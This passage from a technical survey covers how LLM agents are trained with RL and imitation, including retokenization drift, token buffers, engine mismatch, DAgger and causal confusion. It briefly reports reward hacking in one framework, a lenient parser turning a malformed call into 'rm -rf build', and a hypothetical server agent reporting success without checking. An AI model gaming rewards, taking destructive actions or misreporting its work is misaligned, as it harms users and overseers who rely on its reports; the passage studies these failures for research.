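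Any summary can lose a detail that later matters, so *ECHO* (2026) has the agent select old turns to keep instead of summarizing them all. Whenever the history grows too long, the harness rebuilds it from the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that the agent has selected. Each model call is limited to 32,000 tokens, but an attempt with five rebuilds can use up to 192,000 in total. *ECHO* also uses the record of which turns the agent kept to decide which earlier actions to credit for a success.

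Sub-agents are another way to keep the main history short. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes Kimi's Agent Swarm, in which a main agent learns to divide a large search among sub-agents that work in parallel, each with its own history. The swarm scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, and a single agent scored 60.6 percent. Some of this gain may come from shorter histories, but the swarm can also search many more pages, and the two scores don't separate these effects.

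## Can the same text reach the model as different tokens?

A harness can keep every word of the history and still change the model's input, because most harnesses store text while the model takes tokens as input. Each time the text goes back to the model, a tokenizer splits it again, possibly in different places.

### Why re-encoding can change the tokens

Suppose a model writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo", as in an example from LMSYS. The server decodes them and stores the string "Hello", which doesn't record where the model split it. When the tokenizer encodes that string for the next turn, it produces its standard split, which here is the single token "Hello".

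The same text can reach the model as different tokens because most tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but a model chooses tokens one at a time by probability, so it can split the string in a way the tokenizer never would. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gave the problem its name. In its example, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokenizer later splits it into "HAV" and "ING".

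Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They had four models solve addition and school maths problems, with 2,048 answers per model and setting, and compared each answer's tokens with the tokenizer's encoding of the same text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, used a non-standard split in 4 to 5 percent of its answers to the maths problems. In every other setting the share was below 0.4 percent. An affected answer differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of the tokens in any setting. An agent's transcript is much longer and full of code and file paths, so there are more places where its tokens could differ.

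### When the text changes too

When software parses a tool call and writes it out again, the spacing, the order of the arguments, or the capital letter in `False` can change. Dong and Qin constructed nine tool calls to test this, and none came back as the same text. Reapplying a chat template to a stored conversation preserved the text in two of six cases. These constructed cases show how easily the text changes, but not how often it does in practice.

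Mismatches can also occur at the ends of turns. Qwen3's output ends with the marker that closes its turn, but its template puts a newline after that marker. If software appends the next message directly to the model's output, the newline is missing. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating the marker that opens the next one, and it may generate the user marker when the harness is about to send a tool result.

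Two programs can also produce different tokens from the same text if one joins the pieces before tokenizing and the other joins them after. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example with Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool that tokenizes the pieces separately and then joins the tokens. Given "Ok", a newline and the marker that opens a turn, Axolotl produces three tokens. A server that joins the strings first gets only two from the same tokenizer, because the newline disappears. With Llama 2, the bracket that opens an instruction is token 518 in Axolotl and token 29961 with Hugging Face's template. This kind of mismatch affects supervised fine-tuning as much as RL.

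Parsers can change the text more drastically by repairing the model's mistakes. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 13 malformed versions of a valid Qwen3.5 turn that runs `ls`, with faults such as a missing tag or a duplicated parameter, and passed them through four public RL frameworks. Prime-RL still executed a call for 8 of the 13, and slime and Miles each did so for 10. SkyRL uses a different call format, in which only 10 of the versions had an equivalent, and it executed 7 of those. When the parameter appeared twice, every public XML parser kept the last value, so the call ran `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder, instead of `ls`.

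None of the four frameworks penalises such a turn. The reward depends only on the final tests, so training can reinforce the malformed call if the agent succeeds. The model may then learn to write calls that only a lenient parser can read. SWE-Lego's parser failure in OpenCode shows how much harm this can do in another harness.

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter rule on 160 training tasks. One run gave no reward to attempts with invalid calls, but checked the calls only after parsing. It reached a success rate of 74.5 percent, then began to collapse in its 42nd pass through the tasks and developed format problems. Another run also checked the raw output before the parser could repair it, and its success rate stayed around 80 percent.

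### Why reinforcement learning needs the exact tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, the recorded text is the target, and any way of splitting it into tokens works as long as deployment uses the same one. RL makes the tokens the model chose more or less likely depending on how the attempt turned out. If the model generated "Hello" as several tokens but the trainer receives it as one, training adjusts the probability of a token the model didn't choose.

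The later tokens are affected even if the trainer has them right, because their context has changed. The ratio ρₜ from the previous section needs the same context cₜ in both of its probabilities. If the trainer rebuilds the context as ĉₜ, it computes

ρ̂ₜ = π_new(xₜ | ĉₜ) / π_old(xₜ | cₜ) = ρₜ × π_new(xₜ | ĉₜ) / π_new(xₜ | cₜ).

The last factor measures the effect of the changed context, not learning. Before the first update, the new and old models are identical, so ρₜ is 1. But if the token had a probability of 0.60 in the original context and has 0.45 in the rebuilt one, the trainer computes a ratio of 0.75.

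PPO, a common RL algorithm, limits how far one batch of data can move the model by clipping this ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. At a ratio of 0.75, the token's probability appears to have already fallen by a quarter. If the attempt failed, PPO leaves the token out of the update because that apparent drop is already past the limit. If the attempt succeeded, the token counts for three quarters of its proper weight.

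*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes the Miles framework, treats a ratio that drifts away from one as a useful warning sign. But a ratio of one doesn't prove that the tokens are right. Some trainers recompute the old probability themselves, using the rebuilt sequence for both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio then starts at one even if the model never sampled that sequence.

Many RL systems correct for differences between the sampling model and the trained model by reweighting tokens. According to vLLM, this can't repair retokenization drift, because the two sequences don't match token by token. Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a toy model that stores its probabilities in tables. Take the strings aa, ab, ba and bb, and suppose the model has sampled ab. If each string is a single token, a training step of size λ changes the balance between the two strings that begin with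 b:

Δ log [π(ba) / π(bb)] = λ (π(bb) − π(ba)).

If each letter is a token, the step changes the probabilities for the first letter and for the letter after a. It leaves the probabilities for the letter after b unchanged, so the ratio of ba's probability to bb's stays the same. Unless those two strings are equally likely, then however the trainer weights the tokens, the two versions agree only if neither step changes anything. A neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

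Dong and Qin therefore also measured the effect in real networks by splitting some of the sampled tokens in two without changing the text. Splitting about one token in 25 changed the update 0.56 times as much as replacing the whole batch with different data did. However, that rate of splitting is about 50 times the highest rate of drift they found in practice, and real re-encoding mostly merges tokens rather than splitting them.

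The effect on the finished model is also uncertain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of answers and split a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens did better in 14 pairs, by 1.6 percentage points on average, but the 95 percent interval, from −1.2 to 3.8, includes zero.

*AT²PO* (2026) reports this problem in an actual agent, a search agent based on Qwen3-4B. Its training was unstable, which the researchers traced mainly to retokenization drift. Their pipeline converted the model's replies to text between turns so that a parser could find the tool calls. Keeping the original tokens resolved what they call a key source of instability, although others remained. Re-encoding alone rarely changed the tokens in Dong and Qin's test, so changes to the text during this conversion may have contributed too.

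### Token in, token out

The usual remedy is a rule called "token in, token out", which Hugging Face sums up as never re-encoding tokens that the software has already decoded. The training loop then works as follows.

1. The software renders the system prompt, tool definitions and user's request once and puts the tokens in a buffer, with a loss mask of 0.
2. It sends the buffer to the model as token IDs. It appends the tokens that the model samples, unchanged, with a mask of 1, and stores their probabilities.
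3. It decodes a copy of the new tokens to find the tool call, runs the tool and discards the decoded text.
4. It renders the tool result and appends only those new tokens, with a mask of 0.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the task ends, then passes the buffer and the mask to the trainer.

If the model wrote "Hel" and "lo", they stay two tokens throughout. The software also never has to work out afterwards which tokens the model wrote.

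Step 4 is the only delicate one, because a chat template renders whole conversations and can't simply render one message. Hugging Face's solution is to render a dummy conversation twice. Call the tokens A when the conversation ends with a tool call, and B when a tool result follows. If A has n tokens, the method works only if

B[1 … n] = A.

The remaining tokens of B are then the correctly wrapped tool result, followed by the marker that opens the model's next turn. A template with this property is prefix-preserving for tool messages.

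In May 2026, Hugging Face ran the test on 19 model families that developers commonly use for agents, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and gpt-oss. All but Qwen3 passed. When an assistant turn has no reasoning, Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block, but only if the turn is the last in the conversation. Adding a tool result after the turn therefore removes the block, and B no longer begins with A. Changing one line of the template so that it always inserts the block fixes the problem.

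The test deliberately covers only tool messages, so a template can pass and still delete old reasoning when a user message arrives. It also doesn't show that rendering the stored messages again would reproduce the model's tokens. The loop above never re-renders them during training, but a deployed harness might.

### Who keeps the tokens?

A team that can't send token IDs to the model's server can write a renderer by hand for each model, which is code that turns messages into tokens, parses the model's output and adds new messages to an existing sequence. The open-source `renderers` library covers more than a dozen model families. It is written in ordinary Python, which is easier to test than a template, and it extends a sequence only when it can do so safely. But every new model needs a new renderer, and every template change adds maintenance. The renderer also needs special handling for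 rollouts that hit the length limit before the model closes its turn. Without it, the software has to render everything again, and the drift returns.

Hugging Face's single buffer needs only a few lines of code and no separate renderer for each model. *ProRL Agent* (2026) also passes the original token IDs through to the trainer. But this approach requires the training software to exchange tokens directly with the model. An existing harness such as Claude Code sends messages, so it can't use this loop without an intermediary.

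Miles puts a session server in that position. The harness sends its usual list of messages, and the server keeps a token buffer for each task and tokenizes only what is new. It also makes small repairs where new tokens join the buffer. For Qwen3 it adds the missing newline, and for GLM-4.7 it replaces a wrong turn marker and masks the replacement so that the model doesn't learn from it. A new model usually needs a fixed template and a little code for these repairs. The harness must only append messages, and for DeepSeek's models these must be tool messages.

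After each rollout, a comparator in Miles checks the buffer against a fresh rendering of the full message list. It splits both sequences at the markers between messages and checks that the markers agree. Then it decodes the tokens between the markers and compares the resulting strings, so "Hel" plus "lo" counts as equal to "Hello". Any difference outside the model's turns indicates a bug. Differences inside those turns, such as new spaces in a tool call, are unavoidable, and Miles only logs them.

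Agent Lightning, Microsoft's RL framework, gets the exact tokens from vLLM. Its developers worked with the vLLM team to add the `return_token_ids` option to vLLM's OpenAI-compatible API. The harness still sends and receives text, but each response also includes the tokens of the prompt and the reply. Agent Lightning's first approach was to record these tokens and, like MiniMax, treat every model call as a separate training sample, which lets the harness rewrite its history freely.

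### One sample per call or one per task

Making a separate sample for each call uses many more tokens because each sample contains the whole history up to that call. Suppose a task takes 40 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. The task has 40,000 tokens as a single sample, but 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 as 40 samples, about 20 times as many.

*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for coding agents over the same three training steps on the same hardware. Polar is NVIDIA's framework for training in unmodified harnesses, and it can merge calls into longer samples when one prompt continues the previous one.

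| | One sample per call | Merged samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | 1,185 | 218 |
| Total time | 189.5 minutes | 35.2 minutes |
| Average use of the GPUs that generate rollouts | 20.4% | 87.7% |

Merging made training 5.4 times faster. When Xu and colleagues gave every separate call the reward for the whole task, they also saw significant reward hacking, in which the model found ways to earn reward without doing the task properly. They blame this crude way of assigning credit to calls.

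Merging several calls into one training sample is safe only if the sample preserves the tokens the model read at each call. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an easy mistake. Suppose the model wrote the two tokens "Hel" and "lo", but the server re-encoded the history, so the model read the single token "Hello" at its next call. A framework might put the original two tokens back into the training sample so that the calls fit together. The first reply is then correct, but the trainer scores the second in a context that the model never read. A token buffer avoids this only if the model reads from the buffer during the rollout.

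Polar's merging method has this weakness as its paper describes it. It copies the model's original tokens into the merged sample even if the next prompt contained a re-rendered version of them. The paper promises that every token the model trains on is one that it sampled, but this doesn't guarantee that the context is the same. (He and colleagues nevertheless list Polar among the frameworks that don't substitute tokens in this way.)

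Agent Lightning now merges two calls only if the tokens of the earlier prompt and reply exactly match the start of the next prompt. Otherwise it starts a new sample, so drift adds computation but doesn't corrupt the data. In He and colleagues' training run for a coding agent, only 36 percent of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4 samples. They don't say what caused the breaks. Summaries and sub-agents are unlikely to explain many of them, because the harness, mini-SWE-agent, is so simple. Even rare drift would be enough to cause this many breaks. If a task takes 40 calls and one merge in 40 fails, only about 37 percent of rollouts remain a single sample.

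These breaks can also distort the comparison many RL methods make between each attempt and the average reward of several attempts at the same task. Suppose one attempt earns 1 and another earns 0, so the average is 1/2. If drift splits the successful attempt into three samples and the trainer averages over samples, the average becomes 3/4. The successful attempt is then only 1/4 above the average instead of 1/2, and the failed one is 3/4 below it instead of 1/2, although the agent did nothing different.

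He and colleagues argue that trainers should average over whole rollouts instead. In their test, this change alone lowered the best validation score from 35.0 to 33.1 percent. When they also gave each rollout the same weight in the loss, however many samples it produced, the score rose to 38.2 percent. They report one run for each version, so the ranking is only suggestive.

A third option is to process the shared beginnings of samples only once, as MiniMax does, but the trainer needs special code to stop one branch from attending to another. *RTPO* (2026) keeps the contexts exact by recording the model's input at each turn and reusing it in training, including when the harness has shortened the history.

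### The buffer in training, messages in deployment

A token buffer makes training consistent with its own rollouts but doesn't make either consistent with deployment. Users typically reach the finished model through an interface that accepts messages, and the server re-renders the whole message list at every call. The model then receives its earlier tool calls with new spaces or without their original newlines, in a form that never appeared in training.

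The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, warns that even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after RL, but it gives no figures. To prevent this, the developers added a setting that makes the production template copy the model's raw output unchanged into the assistant turns. After every step of a rollout, they render the history with this setting on and check that the string matches the one from training.

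The report's conclusion that the check eliminates the risk seems too strong. The setting tests everything the template writes around the model's turns, but it can't test how the template rebuilds those turns from parsed messages, because it bypasses that step. If production leaves the setting off, a tool call could still come back with different spacing. The comparator in Miles logs such differences without treating them as errors. That makes sense in training, where the model reads the buffer, but the logged differences show how the model's input will change once an ordinary server renders its messages.

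Deployment can also change how software reads the model's output. Laguna's developers found that some open-source parsers were written for servers that deliver one token at a time. When several tokens arrived together, the parser could drop text or produce an invalid tool call, which made it look as if the model had misused its own markers. *What Broke & Why* describes a format-error rate that is zero in training and high in evaluation as a telltale sign of a template mismatch.

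None of this work measures how much this gap reduces performance. A simple experiment would run one RL-trained model on the same tasks twice, once from a token buffer and once through an interface that renders the messages again. Token boundaries alone may account for little of the gap, since earlier research that Dong and Qin cite found models largely robust to unusual splits when they are only generating text. That finding doesn't cover changed text, missing newlines or repaired calls.

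Training on each call as the harness sent it largely avoids the gap between training and deployment inputs, provided the deployed server uses the same template and parser. The model then learns from re-rendered histories because it receives them during its rollouts.

### The same tokens with different probabilities

Training and rollouts can produce different token probabilities even if every token matches. Most RL systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine and compute updates with a separate training engine. Both use the same model parameters but add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order can slightly change the result and therefore the probability of the next token.

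Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem after four failed attempts to train Qwen3-14B to use tools over several turns. In each run, the model learned for a while and then collapsed, and the usual fixes didn't help. They blamed the mismatch between engines but had no run without it for comparison.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) supplied that comparison in May 2026. Its researchers built VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match those of the training engine bit for bit. They measured the mismatch in ordinary systems as

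δₜ = log π_train(xₜ | cₜ) − log π_rollout(xₜ | cₜ),

with the same parameters, tokens and context on both sides. The average difference was small, but in some batches the largest was close to 1, which means that one engine gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with each engine. With the ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753. On a separate set of competition problems, the model trained with the ordinary engine ended at 0.067 and the one trained with VeXact at 0.534. Small numerical differences alone were therefore enough to cause the collapse.

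A more detailed experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The trainer needs an old probability for the ratio ρₜ, which it can either recompute with its own engine or take from the rollout engine's records. Both choices failed with the ordinary engine. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered and eventually dropped to almost zero. When it used the recorded values, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93.

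Recomputing fails because the recomputed probabilities differ from those the rollout engine used to choose the tokens. The recorded values are correct, but the trainer still improves the model as computed by its own engine, and some of those improvements don't carry over to the rollout engine. In the run with recomputed probabilities, a common warning signal, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its earlier version, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

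Reweighting can help here, unlike with retokenization drift, because both engines score the same tokens. The best combination limited the influence of tokens with a large mismatch and discarded whole answers whose total mismatch was large. It came close to VeXact's results, but the researchers needed VeXact as a comparison to tell which settings worked. All the experiments used maths problems, so they don't show how quickly the mismatch would affect an agent with long histories.

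*IsoExec* (Jiang, August 2026) prevents the mismatch in a larger system. It uses a shared specification that lists every choice that can affect rounding, such as the numerical precision and the order of additions. Both engines have to run matching code, and the software compares digital fingerprints of their specifications to confirm that they agree. In a test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this increased the average training step time by 25 percent, from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds.

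IsoExec did not meaningfully improve reward over 50 steps. That is too few to rule out a benefit, since the larger model in the VeXact experiments began to decline only after step 280. But collapse can happen much sooner. Jiang cites a run by the company Fireworks in which GLM-5.2 collapsed at around step 20, while a run with matching engines remained stable.

Partial fixes can add much less overhead. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues kept a few sensitive calculations at higher precision in both engines while training a coding agent. This reduced the mismatch by more than half without slowing the system down. They also tested one of these changes on its own, using higher precision for a parameter that controls how quickly the model's internal memory fades. This raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6 to 55.8, but repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 2 points,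 only slightly less than the gain.

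## What still differs when the format matches exactly?

Even when training and deployment render any history identically, history shift remains, because the deployed agent's own actions can lead to situations that don't appear in its training recordings.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this history shift in two coding models trained on attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran both models and Claude on ten bug-fixing tasks, with 50 attempts per model. An embedding model converted the history at each turn into a point in space, with similar histories close together. The distance between the two models' histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose slowly. Random subsets of Claude's own attempts stayed close to each other, so chance doesn't explain the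 gap. The measurement doesn't show how much the drift lowers the two models' scores.

### How small errors compound

Let ε be the share of steps at which an agent acts differently from the expert, measured on the expert's histories, and let T be the number of steps in a task. If each mistake cost one step and had no further effect, the expected cost would be Tε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost can grow with the square of the task length:

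J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, linear growth gives an extra cost of 0.1 and quadratic growth gives 10.

The figure of 10 is a worst case. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 percent chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake ruins everything that follows, the agent loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its attempts, or 10 steps per attempt on average. If the error rate is 0.001 at every step and the agent still can't recover, the expected loss is about 5 steps.

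The theorem assumes that penalties add up step by step, and it allows for an agent that never recovers from a mistake. Neither fits a coding benchmark very well, because the hidden tests produce a single result at the end, and an agent that opens the wrong file can usually open another. In the example, at most Tε, or 10 percent, of the agent's attempts contain a mistake, so its success rate can't fall more than 10 points below the expert's. The quadratic result therefore doesn't mean that a coding agent's failure rate rises with the square of the task length.

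Experiments in two video games illustrate which examples are missing. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller on a human's laps to steer a racing kart. Adding more laps didn't reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the character kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and the controller had never learned what to do next to one.

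### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows.

1. Collect the expert's trajectories and train a first version of the agent on them.
2. Let the agent attempt tasks itself. The expert may take some of the turns in early rounds, when the agent would otherwise get nowhere.
3. At every step of these attempts, ask the expert what it would do from there, and record the answer.
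4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train the agent again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the version that does best in validation.

If a coding agent has spent five turns in the wrong folder, the new training example contains those five turns, followed by the expert's steps to recover.

DAgger changes where the error rate is measured. Let ε′ be the agent's error rate on histories that it produces itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

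J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′.

DAgger restores linear growth only when the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert can undo any mistake in two extra steps, u is 2, and the bound for an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps is 0.2. If a mistake is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a database, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

The error rate ε′ may well be higher than ε, because the agent has to learn the right action in messier situations. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. The method still worked well in the racing game, where the kart never fell off the track after 15 rounds.

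### When plain imitation is enough

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic penalty as a basic weakness of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on the loss and on what the model can represent. They analysed log loss, which is the loss used in trajectory fine-tuning. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

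V(expert) − V(agent) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

V is the expected total reward, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn. The length of the task, T, affects the loss only through R. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. If only the final result counts, R is 1 and the loss doesn't grow with T.

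The proof uses whole trajectories. Until the agent first disagrees with the expert, their histories are identical, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same along the agent's attempts as along the expert's recordings. Training with log loss keeps this chance small however long the task is. Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the average error per step, so the chance of at least one mistake can grow with the task length T.

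The most important condition for this result is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The quadratic growth can return if the model doesn't use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, or if the expert acts randomly and rewards accumulate over the task.

A 7-billion-parameter model that imitates Claude is unlikely to meet this last condition. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved that when a model can't represent the expert, any objective in the style of next-token prediction has a worst-case error, relative to the best model available, that grows at least in proportion to sequence length.

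Foster and colleagues ran experiments in which each imitator had the same architecture as its expert. Longer episodes didn't hurt the imitator in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert. Foster and colleagues also constructed a case in which DAgger needs far fewer examples even though the task has only two steps, because the expert's first action is hard to imitate but a mistake there is easy to correct. So the theory still leaves good reason to correct the agent on its own histories when a small language model is trained on a much stronger one.

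### What a recording leaves out

No model can reproduce decisions that depended on information it never receives. Suppose a colleague tells a developer that the tax module changed last week, and the developer opens that module at once to fix a billing error. The recording of the developer's commands doesn't include that conversation. A model trained on many such recordings learns to open a plausible file without searching, and more recordings of the same kind don't help. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example in which imitation is impossible because the imitator can't see the speed limit the expert was obeying.

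Finished code leaves out even more. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, shows which files a developer edited, but not how the developer found them or which failed tests led to a revision. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that training on such finished work leaves a model unprepared for the agent loop, and describes two kinds of mid-training data meant to fix this. One is 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, rearranged to show the issue, the relevant files and the successive edits in order. The other is 3.1 billion tokens of attempts by GLM-4.6, with real test results.

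The researchers then fine-tuned each model on either a small set of successful trajectories (0.11 billion tokens) or a larger one (0.7 billion). These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Mid-training | 32B, small set | 32B, larger set | 72B, small set | 72B, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Rearranged pull requests | 39.5 | 54.1 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Pull requests and real attempts | not reported | 56.1 | not reported | 58.5 |

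Training on the pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 8.4 points when it had few real trajectories to learn from, but by only 1.6 points when it had more. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the larger set of real trajectories, although the two sets of trajectories also came from different teachers.

The evidence that the rearrangement itself matters is weaker. Kimi-Dev, an earlier model whose developers taught finding files and editing them as separate skills, scored nearly the same, about 46.0, after fine-tuning on the same small set, although it needed about 150 billion tokens of mid-training. The rearranged data also relies on hindsight. Its "relevant files" are those the finished change modified, so the data includes no searches that led to the wrong file.

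### When an agent treats its own guess as evidence

Missing information causes further trouble once the model acts for itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without the expert's knowledge, learns that each box is equally likely to be the one opened and that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty:

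P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

The "do" marks an action that the model chose itself. In the records, opening a box is evidence of what the expert knew, but the same action chosen by the model is not, even though the two look the same in the history.

Suppose an agent that maintains servers is fine-tuned on logs of human operators who check a dashboard, restart whichever server is faulty, and report the problem solved. The logs omit the dashboard and the agent can't see it, so the agent might guess and restart the staging server. Its history would then look like that of an operator who knew the staging server was faulty, and it might report success without checking.

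Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem has little effect when the observations already include what the expert knew. An error message naming the faulty server would be enough here. Training on the agent's own guesses should also help, because in that data a restart no longer predicts where the fault was.

### Misleading clues in the history

Extra information can also mislead a model. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from pedestrians. It then scores well on recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the model itself brakes, so a model that relies on the light never starts braking.

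In driving experiments in a realistic video game, a model that received the car's past positions predicted unseen expert actions better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, the model with past positions covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the counts varied widely.

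A common form of causal confusion is the copycat problem, in which a model learns to repeat its previous action. For example, a coding agent might learn from an expert that reads long files in sections. If the expert typically reads ten sections before finding the right function, the rule "after a read, read again" is correct nine times out of ten. A model that learns this rule predicts the expert's recorded actions well but may not stop when it reaches the function. Lauffer and colleagues found attempts in which coding agents issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row, but they didn't test whether causal confusion was the reason.

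To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with different subsets of them. They then compare the subsets by asking the expert about informative situations or by trying each subset in the environment. The method worked on small control tasks and games, but an agent's history contains far more possible clues. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form. DAgger, the general alternative, has the drawback of requiring an expert throughout training. According to the same paper, some researchers attribute these failures to feedback between the agent's actions and its inputs, not to causal confusion.

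### Better predictions, worse agents

A developer who watches only the validation loss could miss all of these problems. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on larger models' successful attempts at office tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms, and compared several learning rates. On familiar kinds of tasks with new details, the learning rate that led to the worst predictions of the larger models' trajectories produced the best agent. On new kinds of tasks, all the learning rates ended with similarly good predictions, but one of the agents forgot how to do the tasks.

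One run did best after 5,120 training examples and then got worse. After 10,240 examples, the agent completed only one task and had stopped writing out its reasoning. Whenever a task required changing the current user, it began with `click(a324)`, an example action from its prompt.

Caccia and colleagues blame both history shift and the loss of reasoning abilities learned in pretraining. History shift can't explain `click(a324)`, because this was the agent's first action, so its history contained no earlier mistakes. Memorisation is a better explanation, as it was for the shopping agents that kept writing `click` after it was renamed. The study used only two training runs per setting, but it shows that a falling loss on expert data isn't a safe reason to keep training.

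### Filtering out the failures

Caccia and colleagues discarded every failed attempt before fine-tuning, as developers commonly do. This keeps many bad actions out of the training data, but it also removes many of the situations an agent has to recover from.

Suppose an expert makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of its attempts, and completes a quarter of those attempts and 80 percent of the others. Successful recoveries are then 5 percent of all attempts, and successes without a serious mistake are 64 percent. Filtering out failed attempts leaves a dataset in which only about 7 percent of attempts contain a serious mistake. If the mistake is an install command that breaks a project's other packages, the deployed agent may make it often but have trained on very few examples of repairing it.

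*daVinci-Dev* keeps failed attempts in its mid-training data, where they outnumber successful ones by three to one. Adding the real attempts, both failed and successful, to training data of Python pull requests raised the final score from 52.9 to 53.6 for the smaller model and from 56.5 to 57.8 for the larger one. No comparison isolates the failed attempts, so their contribution is unknown.

An attempt that passes the tests isn't necessarily a good training example. Some tasks are so easy that an agent can succeed even after repeating actions without making progress. Lauffer and colleagues removed attempts that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row, which affected between 4 and 8 percent of their samples. Leaving these attempts in lowered their 32-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 36.4.

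A loss mask can keep mistakes in the history without teaching them, so that the model learns only the steps that repair the damage.

### Correcting the agent's own attempts

Lauffer and colleagues used such a mask in a simplified form of DAgger. The student model started each task, and an expert model took over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finished it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. Because the two models use different formats, the software had to rewrite the history at each handover, and an error in this step could create a new format mismatch.

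The student in the larger experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on 2,000 trajectories from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0 |
| With corrected trajectories, but without the mask | 31.8 |

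The mixture of 961 corrected and 2,000 expert trajectories beat 3,000 expert trajectories by 4 points, or 20 issues, which is a little over one standard error if the two scores are independent. The mask had a clearer effect, because nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the student also learned from its own turns. Training the student only on its own successful attempts made it much worse. The training data therefore has to combine the student's histories with the expert's actions.

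The researchers also conclude that later handovers help more, but their scores for early, middle and late handovers were 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6, which are too close together to support this.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. Either the student or the teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher also records what it would do at every turn. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models in OpenHands, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model as the teacher, and tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

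| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RL | 11.6 | 8.2 |
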